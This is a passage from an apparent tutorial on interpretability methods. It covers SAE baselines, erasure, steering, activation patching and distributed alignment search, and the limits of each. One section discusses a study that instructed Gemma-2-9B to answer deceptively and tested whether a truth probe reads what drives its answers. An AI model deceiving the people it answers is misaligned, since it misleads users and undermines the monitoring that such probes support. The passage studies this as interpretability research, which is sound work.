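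Matched random latents also leave the network unchanged. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) used them on a small network that forecasts implied volatility (the size of future price swings implied by option prices) for a fund that tracks the US stock market. An SAE on this network appeared to find five groups of concepts, which were stable across random seeds. They included moneyness (how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price), interest rates and the level of the market. On new data, probes on the latents also explained 27% to 49% of the variance in four quantities other than moneyness, three of which matched groups that the SAE had found.

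The researchers then changed individual latents and measured how much the forecast moved. As a baseline, they did the same with randomly chosen latents from the same SAE. The moneyness latents moved the forecast 4.49 times as much as their baseline. No other group had a larger average effect than random latents, although one combination of moneyness with another concept had more effect than random pairs did. Without the baseline, all five groups would have looked like successful discoveries, because their latents were stable, had good probe scores and had some effect on the forecast.

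The study concludes that the concepts an SAE encodes are distinct from those the network uses. The baseline supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because the random latents are also part of the SAE's reconstruction and the network may use many of them. A latent for interest rates could fail this test even if it affects the forecast as much as a typical latent does. Comparing its effect with that of a same-sized change in a random direction would show whether the network responds to it more than to an arbitrary disturbance.

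## Do causal interventions settle whether the reported structure is real?

The volatility study tested its latents by intervening, which means changing an activation and running the rest of the network. Probing could not have replaced this test. Deleting every layer after the probed one would not change the probe's accuracy, so that accuracy can't be evidence about what those layers do.

An intervention runs the model's later layers on a changed activation, so the result can contradict a claim that the model uses some structure. But a researcher still has to choose which part of the activation to change. Some methods make this choice with a map trained so that the intervention produces the outputs the researcher predicted, and a successful intervention can then be circular evidence too.

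### Erasing a direction

The simplest intervention removes what a probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) gives (0, 4). If later layers depend on the direction w, the model's output should change.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech by removing them from its activations and measuring the effect on its word predictions. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much removing that property hurt the predictions. Ranking properties by probe accuracy therefore does not show which ones the model uses.

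Erasure can fail by removing too little. Networks often hold several correlated copies of the same information, so researchers usually train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. Information encoded nonlinearly can survive this. For example, no linear probe could read the answer in the earlier prompts that asked for either planet's color, so the procedure would stop before removing anything, even though a later layer could still work out the color. If the output then stayed the same, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the color.

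Erasure can also remove too much, because each direction may carry other information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Canby and colleagues, who say an erasure should be both complete, removing all information about the chosen property, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact.

### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari and colleagues used erasure to examine a single probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded its activation at layer 20 just before it answered "True" or "False". An existing truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

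They then broke the activation down with an SAE of 16,384 latents and ranked the latents by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by gradient. The gradient measures how strongly the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False" responds to a small change in a latent's activity. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings, and 22 were in the top 200 of both. The overlaps expected by chance are 0.02 and 2.4.

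Tiwari and colleagues subtracted sets of 16 latents from the activation and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
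| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

When the researchers removed 54 latents that were high in both rankings, 27% of answers flipped. Removing the latents best aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much but flipped only half as many answers.

The title overstates the case against the probe, because removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The most effective set of 16 latents also came from the probe. The researchers found it by training a mask to reproduce the probe's reading from as few latents as possible, without using the model's answers. So the probe picked up something that influences behavior, but how closely a latent aligned with the probe was a poor guide to whether that latent mattered. Tiwari and colleagues draw this narrower conclusion too.

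The advantage of the latents high in both rankings is also less certain than the table suggests, because the gradient ranking selects latents for their influence on the same answers that the test then measures. When the researchers chose latents using half the statements and tested them on the other half, latents high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents high only in the probe's ranking.

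Tiwari and colleagues also count the direction of the flips as a sign of causal control. Of 800 answers, 86 went from "True" to "False" and only four went the other way. However, Gemma had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the intervention, so far more answers could flip to "False" than to "True". The intervention flipped 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller asymmetry than in the raw counts.

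### Adding a direction

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used steering to compare logit lenses, tuned lenses, SAEs and probes on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. For probes, they added the probe's weights as in the formula. For the other three, they converted the activation into features, raised the chosen feature to α times the largest one, and converted the result back. Lenses don't come with a way back, so the researchers used the pseudoinverse of each lens's matrix.

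Bhalla and colleagues steered language models toward ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts, and had another language model rate how coherent the text was. Steering with the logit lens generally produced the chosen topic most reliably. They suggest that probes had learned spurious correlations and that many SAE latents had wrong labels. But steering often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

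Successful interventions with the logit lens are weak evidence that it finds concepts the middle layers use. The residual stream carries an added vector forward to the unembedding, so adding the logit lens's direction for "coffee" raises the score for "coffee" even if no later layer responds to it. This would happen even in a network with random weights. An effect that this direct route can't produce is better evidence. For example, using the Jacobian lens to swap "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer.

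If steering makes a model's output incoherent, the result is harder to interpret, because the intervention may have disrupted the network rather than activated a concept. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this and found that Gemma always gave a valid answer. The check is useful but lenient, since a disrupted model can still easily answer "True" or "False".

### Swapping in a value from another input

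An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, avoids arbitrary strengths by taking the new value from a real input. It can test a whole algorithm. One standard task shows a network four objects and asks whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two, so that the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate values:

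left = (first object = second object)

right = (third object = fourth object)

answer = (left = right).

Suppose a base input has a matching left pair and a mismatched right pair, so the answer is "no". A source input has a mismatched left pair. If the network computes "left" at some place in a layer, copying the activation at that place from the source into the base should change the answer to "yes", because neither pair now counts as matching. Interchange intervention accuracy is

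number of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / total number of swaps.

With two possible answers, guessing scores 50%. Swaps that have no effect also score about 50% if half of them should leave the answer unchanged.

The test requires the researcher to know where "left" is represented in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes earlier work on a network that had learned this task. No group of neurons corresponded to the intermediate values, but after a rotation of the activation, some of the new coordinates did.

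### Training a map until the swaps work

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. The researcher first chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer, and a number of coordinates k to hold the variable. DAS then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activations by a rotation matrix W.
2. Replace the first k entries of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
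3. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust W to make the algorithm's answer more likely.

The network's weights never change. After training, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

DAS resembles a tuned lens in that training maximizes nearly the same quantity that researchers later cite as evidence. Because the evidence comes from running the real network, there is some protection against circularity, but how much depends on what the learned map can do by itself.

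Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, there is none. Any algorithm that solves a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
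- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues showed that, if one ignores rounding, transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, so it is less demanding than it looks. The third assumption can fail in principle, because some language models have tokens they can never rank first.

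In the proof, the map itself computes the algorithm's answer. Suppose the map turns each activation into a list of coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. After a swap, the first coordinate identifies the source input and the others identify the base input. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation. It can take "left" from the source and "right" from the base, compute the algorithm's answer, and return an activation from which the network gives that answer. The network only needs to be able to output both "yes" and "no". There are always enough unused activations, because each answer has uncountably many activations and there are only countably many mixtures.

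### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the four-object task, the most complex map scored over 80% on a small network with random weights.

They also tested Pythia models on indirect object identification. In a story where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict that Juana receives it. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With the nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% on randomly initialized models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even after full training, only the two largest models could do the task. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the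 task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to do the same task with different algorithms, so they knew which algorithm each network used. The task shows three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair and at least one of the outer pairs match. One algorithm checks, for each outer pair, whether both it and the middle pair match, then combines the two results with OR. The other first checks whether either outer pair matches, then uses AND to combine that result with whether the middle pair matches. The researchers tested both algorithms on both networks.

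| What the network learned | Linear map, correct algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between algorithms |
| OR, then AND | About 100% | About 65% | 100% for both algorithms |

The linear map identified the correct algorithm each time, while the nonlinear map did not distinguish it from the others. Still, the wrong algorithm scored 75%, so researchers should always compare a high score with the scores of other algorithms.

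The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it. A third algorithm for the four-object task copies the first object to an intermediate variable, and every map's accuracy for this algorithm stayed near 50%. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but not 1.28 million.

### Linear maps, simpler maps and new names

One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace, so that a vector's components along a few fixed directions determine the variable's value. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that break this assumption. In these networks, a vector's direction identifies a symbol and its length gives the symbol's position in a sequence, so no rotation puts the two in separate coordinates. When they wrote, they knew of no similar case for a causal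 variable in a pretrained large language model, but a search that uses only linear maps would probably miss one.

Linear maps can also invent structure. *Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear map can link causally unrelated features to imitate the proposed variable. In one task, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step found a pathway through which the subject's gender controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were too limited to recover the right variables in the harder tasks. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of a task.

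Another reply accepts nonlinear maps but weighs their accuracy against their complexity, as with probes. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a complex map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, while a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model improved and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear representations, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. They know of no principled way to trade off accuracy against complexity. *CausalGym*, a 2024 benchmark, borrowed Hewitt and Liang's control task to weigh the two.

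The most convincing reply so far is to require the map to generalize further. In the main experiments on the mango task, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random network, even with a complex map. The trained network still scored 100% with a nonlinear map and reasonably high with a linear one. The map for the random network had evidently depended on the particular names. This test separated the two networks where ordinary held-out data had not, but it covers only one task and one model size.

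### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states counts, almost any object implements almost any program. A common response was to require that the object's causes and effects also match the program's. Geiger and colleagues observe that the theorem defeats this response if the mapping is unrestricted.

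They nevertheless accept the permissive definition. Consider a circuit that compares the first pair of objects but computes the final answer directly from all four, without comparing the second pair separately. Someone can still recover the missing comparison, because if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. They can also control the circuit as if it made that comparison, though this takes fairly complicated changes to the circuit. Under the permissive definition, the circuit therefore implements the two-step algorithm.

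Geiger and colleagues argue that such an implementation need not be a good explanation, because people want explanations to predict what a system will do in new situations. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also be able to solve it with arrows. The missing-step circuit gives no basis for a similar prediction. They therefore connect the choice of permitted maps to prediction, and consider linear maps reasonable only to the extent that they fit how the system works and learns.

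They also point out that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the maps that the theorem shows to exist. This difficulty arose mainly with the algorithm that copies the first object, and the perfect scores on random language models are a reason not to rely on it as a safeguard.

### A pathway that is normally silent

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can affect even a swap along a single direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) summarizes it as a patch that succeeds through a dormant parallel pathway.

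An invented example shows how. Suppose an activation has three coordinates. The first is +1 for Mars and −1 for Earth, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0. The third also gives the planet, and later layers use it. They compute

score = third + 2 × second,

and answer "red" if the score is positive and "blue" if it is negative. Earth's activation is (−1, 0, −1), with a score of −1, and Mars's is (1, 0, 1). The table shows what happens when we replace Earth's component along one direction with Mars's.

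| Direction swapped | New activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Halfway between first and second | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal parts of all three | (1/3, 4/3, 1/3) | 3 |

Swapping the first or second coordinate alone does nothing, but swapping along the direction halfway between them changes the answer to "red". The first coordinate differs between the planets, and the swap spreads this difference into the second, which the network does not normally use. The last row shows a more serious problem for DAS, because training that makes "red" as likely as possible will select this mixed direction over the third coordinate, which the network actually uses.

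Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may be artifacts of how researchers evaluate the result, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. They also disputed how common the problem is. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement isn't simply between supporters and critics of DAS. In the example, the swap shows that the second coordinate can change the answer, but not how the network normally gets from Mars to "red". Swapping each part of the direction separately would expose the problem here, although in a real network the researcher would have to know how to split the direction.

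### Activations the network never produces

No ordinary input gives the second coordinate a value of 1. Interventions often create activations that ordinary inputs don't produce, even when every value comes from a real input, because the combination may be new. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such departures from the usual distribution of activations across a wide range of methods. It also cites experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

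The size of a departure is a poor measure of the damage. In the example, setting the first coordinate to 100 would change nothing, while setting the second to 1 would flip the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* makes a related criticism of one proposed remedy, an extra training loss that reduces the departure overall but doesn't target the harmful part. Other remedies replace activations only with ones sampled from real inputs, or use a generative model to move a steered activation back toward ordinary ones. These make strange activations less likely, but they can't fix a map that has learned the answers.

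### Designing an informative intervention

An intervention is more informative if the researcher fixes the direction before testing it. Otherwise the search for a direction can adapt to the test's result, as in DAS and, to a lesser extent, in the causal editing test for SAEs. The final test should also use inputs that differ from the training data in the relevant way, as the new names did.

The prediction should be specific as well. If an intervention merely disrupts a network so that it answers at random, a predicted change from "True" to "False" will still occur half the time, and five such predictions will all succeed about 3% of the time. If each prediction is instead one digit out of ten, the chance of five successes is 1 in 100,000. Predicting a large change in KL divergence is even less specific than predicting "True" or "False", since almost any damage can produce one.

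Random directions are a fair comparison only if the changes along them are equally large. Tiwari and colleagues matched the number of latents but not the size of the change. Most SAE latents are inactive on a given input, so subtracting 16 random ones usually removes almost nothing, and it's unsurprising that under 1% of answers flipped. Their comparison with the latents best aligned with the probe is fairer. Removing those latents took away more of the activation's length than removing the latents high in both rankings (13.9% compared with 5.7%), but flipped fewer answers.

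These precautions could help settle whether layer six holds the planet or only its color, which the tuned lens's causal checks left open. A researcher could find the direction that separates Mars from Earth on questions about color. Keeping that direction unchanged, they could then replace Earth's value along it with Mars's while the model answers how many moons Earth has. The answer should change from one to two if the direction carries the planet, but stay at one if it carries only the color. Random changes of the same size would show how often an arbitrary change makes the model answer "two".
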